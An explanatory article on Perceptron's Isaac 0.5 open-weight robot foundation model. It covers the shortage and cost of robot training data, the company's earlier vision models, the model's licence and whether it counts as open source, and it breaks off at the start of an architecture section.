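# Isaac 0.5, Perceptron's open-weight model for robots

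## Why robots lack training data, and how general robot models try to overcome it

Isaac 0.5 is a neural network that interprets video, reasons about scenes and controls robots. Perceptron, a company founded by two former Meta researchers, released it on 26 August 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its 36 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is one of the robot foundation models, also called general robot models. Their developers want one network to run many kinds of robot on many kinds of task.

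The main obstacle to building general robot models is a lack of training data. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web, but no comparable store of robot experience exists, because someone has to run a robot to produce it. Perceptron's model card, *Isaac 0.5*, lists a million hours of general video and 100,000 hours of robot experience as training material. Much of the company's case for the model is that cheap video can reduce the need for costly robot recordings.

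### A programmed arm and a learned policy

Picture a factory arm that lifts identical boxes from one spot on a conveyor and sets them on a pallet. An engineer specifies a series of positions for the gripper, and software computes the joint angles that reach each one. For a flat arm with two joints and two links of length l, plain geometry links the angles θ₁ and θ₂ to the gripper's position (x, y):

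x = l cos θ₁ + l cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l sin θ₁ + l sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The software runs these equations backwards to look for angles that produce the position the engineer wants. The tutorial *Robot Learning* (Capuano, Pascal and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as a valid choice in controlled, static settings like factories. They work less well elsewhere, partly because engineers usually build sensing, planning and motor control as separate modules, so a change in the lighting can cause errors in the sensing module and every module after it. Equations for friction and for soft objects are also often poor approximations. Engineers must respecify goals and constraints at several stages for each new task or robot.

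Suppose a warehouse wants a robot that reads the label on a parcel, chooses the right box from a row of them and places the parcel inside. Parcels come in all sizes and land at odd angles, sometimes with the label underneath, so nobody can write out the gripper positions in advance. The robot needs a policy, a program that turns what it senses into its next movements, and a neural network can learn one from examples. A person steers the robot through the job many times while software records the camera pictures, the joint positions and the person's command at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until its output for a recorded picture and set of joint positions is close to the command the person gave. Researchers call this imitation learning. The *LeRobot documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to its open-source robot-learning library, reduces it to four steps: teleoperate, record,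 train, deploy.

A policy trained on only a few hundred parcels may fail on an unusual one. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generation model on demonstrations from a two-armed robot, in tasks such as placing a cup on a coaster. The model had no earlier training on hand or robot movements. It succeeded in 40% of trials with familiar objects and in none with unfamiliar ones.

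### What a general robot model adds

Most developers have tried to remedy the lack of training data by starting from a network that has already learned a good deal about the world. Software splits the input to such networks into small units called tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token usually represents a small patch of the image. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and outputs text. Given a picture of the parcel and the sorting rule, it can output the postcode and name the correct box, but it cannot move an arm.

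A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model extended to output robot movements. For the parcel job, it would take in the camera pictures, the instruction and the arm's current joint positions, and output numbers that move the arm and open or close the gripper. Developers hope that the vision-language model's knowledge of labels, postcodes and boxes carries over, so that the robot demonstrations have to teach only the movement.

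That movement depends on the embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its own joints, sensors and commands. The same list of numbers that lowers one arm into a box might swing another into the shelf. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) divides the mismatch between a data source and the robot using it into five parts: the shape of the body, the meaning of its commands, what its cameras and touch sensors pick up, its forces and friction, and its timing. Recordings from one warehouse's arm are therefore only partly useful for a different arm in another warehouse.

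Developers deal with this by pretraining a model on a large mixed collection of data, then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings from the robot that will do the job. That set can be quite small. Ma and colleagues, for example, used 100 demonstrations for each of 15 tasks. A warehouse could likewise download a general model and fine-tune it on recordings of its own robot arm sorting parcels.

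In operation, these models usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted in one step. Qualcomm's *Pi0.5*, a listing for a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, gives a chunk size of 50, which is one second of motion for an arm that takes 50 commands a second. If the parcel slips during that second and the robot doesn't detect it, the arm finishes the movement without the parcel. Closed-loop control guards against this by having the robot keep observing and correct its movements as it goes. Programmed robots have long used a simple form of it, in which the controller measures the gap between the target position and the actual one and adds a correction in proportion. Speed is the difficulty for a large network, because shorter chunks allow quicker corrections but require the network to run more often.

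### Four kinds of training data

Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot recordings total about 20,000 hours, on the most generous count. The supply grows slowly. Fifty people worked for twelve months to produce the 350 hours in the DROID dataset, and AgiBot World used a fleet of 100 robots to collect 2,976 hours. A single release of first-person video, Egocentric-100K, has 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers. Developers therefore combine robot recordings with data that is easier to get, and Perceptron sorts the data it uses into four kinds.

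General video is footage of any sort, such as a film about a postal depot or a clip of someone unpacking a delivery. Perceptron says it contributes a vast range of objects, places and activities. A network can learn from it what parcels look like, that they fall when a hand lets go, and in what order people do things. But it contains no robot commands, and the camera is often too far away or on the wrong side to show what the fingers are doing.

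Egocentric video comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task. A camera on a warehouse worker's forehead would record the reach, the grip and the release, close up and in order. To turn this video into robot training data, software has to estimate the hand's position in each frame and convert it into gripper movements, so the resulting commands are also estimates. Rick Zhuang of the chipmaker Nvidia told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*) that recognising an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool, especially when the camera moves and objects are partly hidden. The video also doesn't capture force or touch. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, describes a seamstress who feels through her fingertips whether the cloth lies straight, which her head camera can't record.

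UMI data takes its name from the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera attached. A person uses it to pick up parcels without a robot. The rig in *EgoGuide* (2026), a recent version, records views from the wrist and head, along with the gripper's state and position. These recordings are close to what a robot with the same gripper would see and do, but they don't reflect the limits of a robot's arm. A person can twist the gripper into a corner that the robot's joints cannot reach, or move it faster than the robot's motors allow. *EgoLive* (2026) adds that these devices typically suit particular robots and transfer poorly to others.

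To collect teleoperation data, a person steers the robot itself while the system stores every command. For the parcel robot, only this kind of data contains exactly what the policy must output. But it has faults that more money does not fix. Pei points out that operators do not touch the objects, so their demonstrations lack the ways in which people use contact, such as sliding a parcel along the wall of the box to straighten it. Robot recordings also resemble one another, since most come from fixed workstations and scripted tasks. They contain fewer movements per hour than egocentric video because robot arms move slowly and often stand idle. In a sample of 100 hours of each kind, Ma and colleagues counted roughly 45,000 separate movement sequences in egocentric video and about 8,000 in robot recordings.

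### What an hour costs

Ma and colleagues describe egocentric video as substantially cheaper than teleoperation but give no hourly price for either. The only specific price they give is about $20,000 for a low-cost ALOHA-type teleoperation station. Hourly prices come from industry estimates for China collected by Pei, 易's inquiries in the Chinese market, and a calculation for North America in *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026). *AoE* (2026) estimates the cost of equipping one collector. The table converts yuan at the rate used in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, about 6.8 to the dollar.

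| Kind of data | Equipment for one collector | Price of an hour | Whose estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General video | None | No capture cost; filtering and labelling take computing time | Ma and colleagues, *AoE* |
| Egocentric video | From a single camera to over $2,000 for headsets or motion-capture gloves | $15–29 in China | Pei, *AoE* |
| UMI data | $300–800 | $0.60–1.20 per episode | Pei, *AoE* |
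| Teleoperation data | About $20,000 to over $50,000 | $73–146 in China; about $290 in North America for labour alone | Pei, *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Ma and colleagues, *AoE* |

These numbers are rough. Pei warns that the Chinese ones are order-of-magnitude estimates from secondary sources. However, 易 found the same range for teleoperation, and *PyRUA-DataFarm* reports a Chinese quote of $117, which is within that range. The North American figure could be from $190 to $520, depending on the assumptions. It also comes from the developers of a competing method, which generates robot data in simulation at an average of $107 for the first hour of a task and $81 for each further hour.

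The hourly cost of UMI data is the hardest to estimate, because Pei prices it by the episode, a single performance of a task. One large collection of this type, YUBI, contains 1.2 million episodes in 8,434 hours, or about 25 seconds each. At that length, an hour of data would cost roughly $85 to $170, as much as Chinese teleoperation. With two-minute episodes, it would cost $18 to $36. 易 gives a range of $15 to $44 an hour for robot-free data in general, which is closer to the estimate for two-minute episodes.

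On Pei's figures, an hour of teleoperation costs about five times as much as an hour of egocentric video. The gap per demonstration may be even wider. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that one hour of one person's work yields about 14 minutes (38 episodes) of teleoperation, which required two people, or 45 minutes (214 episodes) of human video.

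The number of hours of footage depends on whether the count includes rejected recordings. 易 tried out a Chinese platform that pays people to film themselves, and recorded about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan ($1.50). Customers may later reject some of what the platform accepted. Even so, supply is growing very quickly. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on men and women who film their housework for money, and the start-up Memories.ai told Shao that its contributors recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial.

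Nothing similar has happened with teleoperation, partly because of price. At the rates in the table, 100,000 hours would cost $7 million to $15 million in China, or about $29 million in North American labour. A well-funded company could pay that, but it would still need the robots, the operators and, above all, enough different places to put them.

### From RT-2 to the models of 2026

Building robot policies on vision-language models took hold in 2023 with Google DeepMind's RT-2, which wrote robot movements as tokens, much as a language model writes words. Meanwhile, other groups pooled their recordings in the Open X-Embodiment collection, which combined 60 datasets from 22 robot embodiments but held only 2,000 to 3,000 hours by Ma and colleagues' count. Two open models followed in 2024. Octo learned from 25 robot datasets and was not built on a large vision-language model, so *Towards Agentic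 Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a conventional policy. OpenVLA took RT-2's approach and made its weights public. Neither model used video from outside robotics, according to Perceptron's comparison of open models.

Physical Intelligence took a different approach in late 2024 with π0, which generates movements as continuous values and learned from more than 10,000 hours of the company's own robot recordings. Its 2025 successor, π0.5, added web data and other sources, and cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Nvidia's GR00T N1 applied the approach to humanoid robots the same year. In 2026 many groups turned to world-action models, which learn to predict future video along with the robot's movements, and human video became a main source of training data. Nvidia pretrained GR00T 2, released in November, on more than 400,000 hours of first-person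 video, as well as hand-held-gripper and teleoperation data. General-purpose models have also begun to compete with models trained for robots. On RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, Qin and colleagues report an average success rate of 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without task-specific fine-tuning, against 19.3% for the best trained robot policy in their comparison and 6.9% for π0.5. However, GPT-6 Astra is slow and expensive to run as a robot controller.

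## November 2024 to May 2026: Perceptron's first models could see but not act

Perceptron's founders, Armen Aghajanyan and Akshat Shrivastava, were research scientists at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. Perceptron, based in Bellevue, Washington, dates its founding to November 2024, but VentureBeat found a state corporate filing from 9 October 2024 that lists both founders. Aghajanyan, the chief executive, had spent nearly six years at Meta. Shrivastava, the chief technology officer, wrote at the time that the company grew out of his work on efficiency, multimodality and new model architectures.

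They wanted to build AI for the physical world, and robotics was only one part of that. The company's later list of uses also includes factory inspection, sports highlights, satellite images and security cameras. Its first three generations of models interpreted images or video for customers in fields like these.

### Chameleon: images and text in one sequence

In the card for its first model, *Isaac-0.1-Base*, Perceptron describes its founders as the team behind Chameleon, a family of models that Meta published in May 2024. The Chameleon paper is credited collectively to the "Chameleon Team". Aghajanyan co-wrote the paper on Chameleon's forerunner, CM3Leon, which Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced as a text-to-image model that needed a fifth of the training computation of comparable methods. Both founders were joint first authors of the paper on MoMa, a follow-up to Chameleon.

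Most vision-language models of the time used late fusion, in which separately trained networks process the image and the text before the system combines the results. VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* explains that late fusion works well but limits a model's ability to connect images with text or to alternate between them in its output. Chameleon used early fusion, converting each image into tokens from a fixed list and training a single network on text and images together from the start.

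Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, describe the conversion. Software turns an image of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens, so there is one token for every 256 pixels. Each token is one of 8,192 possible image codes. The full vocabulary has 65,536 entries, and the remaining ones are for text. Training then teaches the network to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

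L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the next text or image token, and p is the probability the network gave it. To generate an image, the network outputs 1,024 image tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

Converting an image to tokens discards a lot of information. Each token is one of 8,192 codes, so it carries 13 bits, and the tokens for one image total about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels. Details such as the small print on a parcel label could easily be lost.

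Meta trained two versions of Chameleon, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, using more than 5 million hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. VentureBeat says the dataset had 4.4 trillion tokens, while Lin and colleagues say the models trained on about 10 trillion, which would mean a little over two passes through the data. The larger model beat Flamingo and LLaVA-1.5 at captioning images and answering questions about them, and did about as well as text-only models such as Mixtral 8x7B on commonsense reasoning.

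RT-2 had shown in 2023 that robot movements can also be represented as tokens, so a network of this kind could in principle process them in the same sequence. VentureBeat's article had already suggested that early fusion might improve robot models.

MoMa addressed a more immediate problem, the amount of computation that training required. Lin and colleagues replaced parts of the network with mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, but use only a few for each token. They reserved four experts for text and four for images. Their model needed 3.7 times less computation than an ordinary network to reach the same training loss, while a model with eight experts that handled both kinds of token needed 3 times less. The reduction was larger for images (5.2 times) than for text (2.6 times). However, the model processed tokens 17% more slowly than the ordinary network,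 which offset some of the gain.

They also tried letting tokens skip whole layers. This raised the saving to 4.2 times during training but made the model worse at generating output. In training, each layer picked the highest-scoring tokens from a whole batch. A model generating one token at a time can't make that comparison because the later tokens don't exist yet, so an extra network predicted the choices, and it made too many mistakes. Isaac 0.5 also has a mixture of experts but assigns tokens differently.

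### Isaac 0.1: answers that point

Perceptron released Isaac 0.1 in September 2025. It has about 2 billion parameters, and Perceptron's download is 10.3 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming graphics cards. Despite its ties to Chameleon, the company built Isaac 0.1 from two existing models rather than training a single network from scratch. The model card lists them as Qwen3-1.7B, a language model from Alibaba, and SigLIP2, an image encoder from Google. Joining separately trained networks is closer to late fusion, and it spared the company, then less than a year old, most of the cost of pretraining.

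The model specialised in pointing. If a user shows it a photograph of a machine and asks what is broken, it can answer in words and mark the place in the image. For the parcel job, it could name the right box and draw a rectangle around it. Perceptron calls this "conversational pointing" and says it reduces hallucinations, but gives no figure. A more certain benefit is that a person can check the marked place and easily spot a mistake, such as a wrong box marked because the model misread a label.

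Isaac 0.1 can also learn a new category from a few annotated pictures in the prompt. A factory could show it pictures of three scratched casings and ask it to find more. Conventional detectors, such as those in the YOLO family, normally need further training to do this. Perceptron's *User Guide Isaac 0.1* lists finding objects, counting them and describing scenes as core capabilities. In its launch post, *Isaac 0.1*, fal, a company that hosts the model, said video reasoning would come "soon".

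Perceptron's main claim was that Isaac 0.1 matched or exceeded the capabilities of models over 50 times its size, meaning those with more than 100 billion parameters. Perceptron's *Isaac 0.1*, a description for the hosting service Replicate, limits the claim to perception tasks. The narrower claim is easier to believe, since a small network can specialise in locating objects without holding the general knowledge of a large one. The model card presents the scores only as charts, and its text doesn't name the benchmarks or the larger models.

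The weights were free to download for non-commercial use. fal's *Isaac 0.1 [OpenAI Compatible Endpoint]* lists a price of $0.26 per million input tokens and $2.17 per million output tokens for running the model on fal's servers.

### Isaac 0.2: optional reasoning and a zoom tool

Isaac 0.2 followed in December 2025, as a preview with 2 billion parameters and a smaller version with 1 billion. Perceptron's *Isaac-0.2-1B* describes two main additions. The first was optional reasoning, in which the model writes a short chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Perceptron recommends this for small objects, ambiguous layouts and decisions that take several steps. Answers take longer with reasoning because the model generates the extra text first.

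Focus, the other addition, lets the model zoom in on part of an image. If the camera shows a shelf of parcels and the postcode on one covers only a few dozen pixels, the model can select that region. Software then crops and enlarges it and runs the model again on the result. According to Voxel51's *Isaac-0.2 FiftyOne Model Zoo Integration*, a guide to using the model with a program for managing image collections, Focus works only for tasks that return rectangles, such as detecting objects or locating text. The same guide limits images to 60 megapixels and the model's total input at one time to 16,384 tokens.

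This time Perceptron claimed better results than systems 10 times larger, on visual reasoning as well as perception. The scores are again in a chart, so it is hard to say how much of the change from 50 times to 10 comes from harder tests or stronger rivals. Perceptron also advertises that the 2-billion-parameter version produces its first token in less than 200 milliseconds. The licence remained non-commercial.

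### Mk1: a closed model for video

In May 2026 Perceptron launched its flagship model, Mk1 ("Mark One"), after 16 months of development, according to VentureBeat. Mk1 processes video at up to two frames a second and takes in about 32,000 tokens at once, twice as many as Isaac 0.2. A user can ask when something happens in a long recording and get time codes back. In Perceptron's example, the model determines whether a basketball shot beat the buzzer by comparing the ball's position with the shot clock. When VentureBeat tried Mk1 on a 1906 film of skyscraper construction, the model correctly described workers hanging from ropes and dated the footage to the early 1900s.

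The launch announcement gives no parameter count, but it came with more specific comparisons than the Isaac cards. VentureBeat reports these scores from Perceptron's charts:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mk1 | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmbSpatialBench | Where objects are in relation to one another | 85.1 | Qwen3.5-27B about 84.5; Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 78.4 |
| RefSpatialBench | Finding a place from a description in words | 72.4 | GPT-5m 9.0; Claude Sonnet 4.5 2.2 |
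| EgoSchema, hard subset | First-person video in which the first and last frames are not enough | 41.4 | Qwen3.5-27B level with Mk1; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 25.0 |
| VSI-Bench | Space and layout in video | 88.5 | All lower |

Mk1 probably had such a huge lead on RefSpatialBench because the test requires a model to return a location in the image, which Perceptron had been training its models to do since Isaac 0.1. The scores of 2.2 and 9.0 suggest that the general-purpose models had barely learned to do it. Mk1 beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B by about half a point on one test and tied it on another. The hard subset of EgoSchema was difficult for every model in the table. Its questions offer five answers each, so guessing would score about 20.

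Price was the stronger argument for Mk1. Perceptron charged $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, less than fal's price for the much smaller Isaac 0.1. Perceptron's chart combines the two prices into about $0.30 per million tokens, which corresponds to eight input tokens per output token. On the same chart, GPT-5 costs nearly $2.00 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about $3.00, so Mk1 was 85 to 90% cheaper. A company monitoring dozens of cameras all day would care more about that saving than about a few points on a benchmark.

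### Open weights for small models, an interface for the flagship

Isaac 0.1's licence, Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, allows people to use, change and share the weights only for non-commercial purposes, so "open-weight" describes the model more accurately than Perceptron's term, "open-source". A university laboratory could download and fine-tune Isaac 0.1 or 0.2 for free, but a warehouse that wanted to sort parcels with either model would need a commercial licence. Perceptron sold these licences, including to companies that wanted to run the weights on their own machines.

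Mk1's weights were not available for download. Customers send images or video to Perceptron's servers and pay by the token. On Amazon's marketplace, they can buy credit that works for both Mk1 and the Isaac models, in blocks of $100, $1,000 or $10,000.

VentureBeat interprets the split as a way to support both open-source developers and industrial customers. The split also matches where the models run, since the small Isaac models are for cameras and other devices with little computing power, where sending data to a distant server would take too long. Free weights get developers used to the company's tools and cost it little revenue, as long as commercial users have to pay. Mk1 was the product that competed with Google and OpenAI on price, and publishing its weights would have let other hosts undercut Perceptron.

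This arrangement was awkward for robotics because developers couldn't download Perceptron's best model and fine-tune it for their own robots. The company instead offered in-context learning, which can teach Mk1 a new kind of object from a few examples but doesn't give it a new kind of output. Perceptron dropped the non-commercial condition with Isaac 0.5, which has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

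### From a point in an image to a movement

At the launch of Mk1, Shrivastava called robotics the hardest test of physical AI because it "demands perception, reasoning, and action in one closed loop". He said Perceptron had built Mk1 to meet that standard. But Perceptron does not describe any of its models up to then as issuing motor commands. Isaac 0.2 returns text, points, rectangles and polygons. Mk1 returns text, similar annotations and time codes for video.

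A robot can use a point in an image, but only with help from other software. Take a camera with a focal length of f pixels, and a parcel whose image lies u pixels to the right of the centre. If the parcel is at distance Z in front of the camera, its sideways position X is

X = uZ / f

With f = 600 and u = 120, the parcel is 20 centimetres to the right if it is one metre away, and 40 centimetres if it is two metres away. So the robot also needs to know the distance, perhaps from a depth camera. Other programs must then compute the joint angles, plan a path that avoids the shelf and choose how firmly to grip. This is the traditional robot design of separate modules, with a better module for perception.

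The models were also too slow to control an arm directly. An arm that takes 50 commands a second carries out 25 between two of Mk1's video frames. Even Isaac 0.2 takes 200 milliseconds to produce its first token, and the arm would carry out 10 commands in that time. Models this slow can choose which parcel to pick up next or check afterwards whether it reached the box, but they can't correct a grip as the parcel slips.

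Perceptron therefore offered Mk1 to robot developers for slower jobs: pointing out where to grasp, combining the views of several cameras and detecting whether a task had succeeded. Some partners also used Mk1 to prepare training data by sorting and labeling teleoperation recordings. Perceptron's marketplace listing includes a service that takes egocentric or robot video and labels each step of the task and what each hand is doing. It also estimates the positions of 21 joints per hand. Other companies could train policies on the result. Isaac 0.5 was the first model in the family that Perceptron described as taking in a robot's state and producing robot actions itself.

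## August 2026: what Perceptron released, and how open it is

Perceptron announced Isaac 0.5 on 26 August 2026, but on 27 August the model card still listed the weights as "coming soon". That evening in Korea, 마 (2026) reported in *메타 AI 연구소 출신이 설립한 '퍼셉트론', 뭘 만드나?*, on the news site AI Post, that Perceptron had already released the code and the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) in full.

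The upload followed within about a day. Perceptron's *Publish portable Isaac-0.5 artifact*, a request to add files to the model's Hugging Face page, describes a complete checkpoint in 42 parts. By 28 August Perceptron had closed one such request and the page had a tag for the weights' file format, so the company probably uploaded the weights on 27 or 28 August. With 36 billion parameters at four bytes each, the download is about 144 gigabytes, 14 times the size of Isaac 0.1.

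### Weights that need Perceptron's own code

The request also added code for running the model in two Hugging Face libraries: LeRobot, which is for robot learning, and Transformers, a general library for running neural networks that lets developers load many open models with a few lines of code. But by 8 September Perceptron was warning on the model card that the model did not currently support direct use in Transformers or the standard version of LeRobot.

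Users instead download a separate code repository, Perceptron Isaac, and switch to a particular version of it. They then switch to a particular version of LeRobot that contains a Perceptron extension, and install other software in the exact versions that Perceptron lists. Fixing versions this way, which programmers call pinning, keeps every user on a combination that Perceptron supports. This matters for robots because a policy outputs plain numbers, which software has to convert into joint positions using the right order and scale for each joint. If a newer version of that software changes the scale, the arm may move to the wrong place without any error message.

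The drawback is that users don't get improvements to LeRobot until Perceptron adopts them. If a warehouse buys a new arm in October and LeRobot's developers add support for it that month, the warehouse would have to wait or copy that support into the older version itself. A robotics laboratory could probably do the copying, but a company without its own programmers could not.

Perceptron changed other parts of the card between 27 August and 8 September. It had first promised "base and action-capable weights", which suggests two sets, one for general use and one trained to control robots. The later version lists only "checkpoint weights". Perceptron also split the list of contents between the model page and the code repository, and dropped Physical Intelligence's π0.7 from its comparison with other models. The page showed only 463 downloads in the previous month, but the weights had been available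 for less than two weeks, and few people have the hardware for a model of this size.

### What a user gets

The September card lists these parts:

| Part | Where it is | What a user can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint weights | Model page | Run the model or train it further |
| Action configurations | Model page | Choose between continuous movements and movements written as tokens |
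| Output formats | Model page | Pass the model's text, points, object tracks and task estimates to other software |
| Manifests for the checkpoint, the data and the model's inputs and outputs | Model page | Check what the files contain and what the model expects |
| Technical report | Model page | Read Perceptron's account of the model |
| Code for action training, fine-tuning and inference | Code repository | Train the model on new demonstrations and run the result |
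| LeRobot integration and policy server | Code repository | Connect the model to a robot |
| Evaluation code, task definitions and rollout manifests | Code repository | Repeat Perceptron's tests |
| Guides | Code repository | Reproduce results and deploy the model |

A manifest is a file that lists the contents of a collection. A rollout is a robot's single attempt at a task. The policy server is a program that runs the model on a powerful computer and exchanges data with the robot, so the robot doesn't have to carry that computer.

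For the parcel job, this is most of the software a warehouse would need to fine-tune the model on its own recordings and connect it to an arm. An engineer who wanted to keep the existing control software could use Isaac 0.5 only to find the parcel and the right box, as with Perceptron's earlier models.

The main omission from the list is the training data, which Perceptron says totals three trillion tokens and includes recordings from more than 35 robot systems. The list also has no code for preparing the video, such as the software that turned raw footage into training targets.

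Perceptron doesn't say on the card why it withheld the data, but there are some likely reasons. Other people may own the copyright in much of the video. The data would also be hard to distribute, since at one gigabyte an hour the million hours of general video alone would fill a petabyte, about 7,000 times the size of the checkpoint. Competitors would also want the robot recordings.

A warehouse operator doesn't need this data, but researchers do if they want to check Perceptron's claims. Without it, they can fine-tune the model and measure how well it works on their own robot, but they cannot retrain it with less video to test the release's central claim, that video replaces robot recordings. They also can't easily rule out that the training data included scenes very similar to those in a test.

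Tencent released more of its data with a comparable model than Perceptron did with Isaac 0.5. *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, a newsletter article by topicqueue, reports that Tencent published the weights and training code of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with 2,163 hours of a roughly 10,000-hour dataset. That is too little data to repeat the full training, but researchers can inspect the recordings and train smaller models on them. The article also reports that Alibaba's Qwen team gave only pilot participants access to the weights of its own robot model. Isaac 0.5 is therefore more open than Alibaba's model and less open than Tencent's.

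### Whether Isaac 0.5 is open source

Perceptron calls Isaac 0.5 an "open foundation model" and marks it "Yes" under "Open source" in its comparison table. Perceptron had already used the term loosely for the non-commercial Isaac 0.1.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make those freedoms practical, developers must release the parameters, the code and detailed information about the training data.

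Isaac 0.5 meets the definition's requirement for parameters, since anyone can download them under an approved licence. It may not meet the requirement for code, which includes all the code developers used to train and run the system and to process and filter its data. Perceptron lists code for action training, fine-tuning and inference, which covers running the model but perhaps only part of its training.

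The data requirement is the hardest to meet. The Initiative requires developers to describe their data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though not to publish the data itself, which privacy and copyright law would often prevent. Developers must explain where the data came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and list where others can obtain any part that is public or for sale. On the card, Perceptron gives total hours and describes four kinds of data but names no dataset. That falls well short, so the model can qualify only if the technical report and the data manifest supply the rest.

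A full description of Isaac 0.5's training data might have to cover Alibaba's data as well as Perceptron's. The model's core is a network from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Perceptron may have started from weights that Alibaba had already trained, as it did for Isaac 0.1. Alibaba has not published its training data.

Some free-software advocates consider the Initiative's definition too lenient and argue that an open-source model must come with its data. Isaac 0.5 does not meet that requirement, whereas Octo, which has the same "Yes" in Perceptron's table, was trained on robot datasets that anyone can download. "Open-weight" remains the safer description of Isaac 0.5, though Perceptron has also published much of the code.

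### What the licence permits

For most companies, the licence matters more than the label. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying Perceptron or asking its permission. A warehouse operator could fine-tune the model on its own parcels and keep the new weights private, and a robot manufacturer could install it in every arm it sells. The licence is also irrevocable, so anyone who has the weights can keep using them even if Perceptron's next model is closed.

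The licence's conditions are light. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Contributors also let users use any of their patents that their contributions would otherwise infringe. A user who sues someone for patent infringement over the model loses that permission.

Apache 2.0 provides no warranty, which matters more for a robot arm than for a program that describes photographs. If the arm hits a worker, the warehouse using it cannot claim that the licence promised the model was fit for the job. The warehouse would have to do its own safety testing and install safeguards such as barriers and emergency stops.

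### A general model with an industrial market in view

On the model card, Perceptron presents Isaac 0.5 as a model for robot learning in general. The company suggests that teams fine-tune the model as a policy or use its visual outputs "inside a planner, controller, or data engine". The card doesn't mention warehouses or factories.

마 writes that developers in manufacturing, logistics, warehousing and mobility can fine-tune the model for their own robots and put it to work immediately. In the article's example, which is close to the parcel job, a robot reads the labels on packages, analyses the space and plans the order in which to pick things up. "Immediately" was too optimistic, because the weights were still missing and a warehouse would also need to collect demonstrations, connect the model to its robots and test the result.

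Perceptron has already marketed Mk1, its closed video model of May 2026, to industrial customers. The press release suggests using Mk1 in factories, construction sites and warehouses for jobs such as detecting defective products, spotting breaches of workplace-safety rules and reading analogue instruments. These jobs need only a fixed camera and don't involve moving anything, so they are little evidence that Isaac 0.5 can sort parcels.

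Aghajanyan also argues more broadly for general models. Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm, quotes him as saying that robots need models that understand the physical world, and that control then becomes "a thin layer on top". He accepts that companies can solve narrow tasks by collecting demonstrations and fine-tuning policies, but says this approach "will not scale". Releasing Isaac 0.5 fits this view, because other companies can then do the narrow work on top of Perceptron's model.

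However, Bessemer also points out that purpose-built systems for warehouse automation and industrial inspection already earn money. They work in restricted settings, where developers can make them reliable enough today. A warehouse that handles identical boxes has little reason to replace such a system with a 36-billion-parameter network. Isaac 0.5 has a better chance where parcels and layouts vary too much for a specialised system, but reliability is harder to achieve there.

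Nobody needs a commercial licence for Isaac 0.5, so Perceptron has to earn money from it in other ways. On the model card, the company invites customers who want help with deployment to contact its sales team.

Perceptron reportedly raised $16 million in seed funding, a start-up's first substantial round. That is not much for a project of this kind. Even at Chinese prices, 100,000 hours of teleoperation would cost between about half and nearly all of that sum. Unless Perceptron had other money, it probably got many of its robot recordings more cheaply, perhaps from public collections or partners. The card has no breakdown of their sources.

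### Other products called Isaac

Perceptron's models have no connection with Nvidia's Isaac, a much better-known platform for developing robots. The two are easy to confuse because both companies offer open models for robots and have industrial users in mind. Rojas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that Nvidia added a humanoid robot reference design, datasets and simulation tools to its platform in October 2026, with factories and warehouses among the intended settings. The platform also includes the GR00T models.

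Another part of it is Isaac ROS, which *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development* (Washabaugh, 2026) describes as a collection of packages that run on graphics processors. The packages extend ROS, an open-source framework with nearly 1.3 million users. Perceptron's Isaac 0.5 is a single neural network with supporting code and has no simulator or robot design of its own.

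The name "Isaac" is also confusing within LeRobot, because Nvidia (2026) announced in January 2026 that it and Hugging Face had integrated Nvidia's Isaac models and libraries into LeRobot. A developer who looks for "Isaac" in the standard version may therefore find Nvidia's software instead of Perceptron's model, which needs the pinned version.

Isaac 0.5 has almost the same name as Isaac 1, a home robot that Weave Robotics launched in July 2026, less than two months before Perceptron released its model. *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes it as a $7,999 robot on wheels that folds laundry and tidies up.

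## How the 36-billion-parameter network saves computation

Isaac 0.5 has about 18 times as many parameters as Isaac 0.2. If it used all of them for every token, it would probably be too slow to control a robot arm. Instead, it runs only a small part of the network for each token, and it can run less for a patch of empty conveyor belt than for a digit in a postcode.

### One sequence for everything the robot senses

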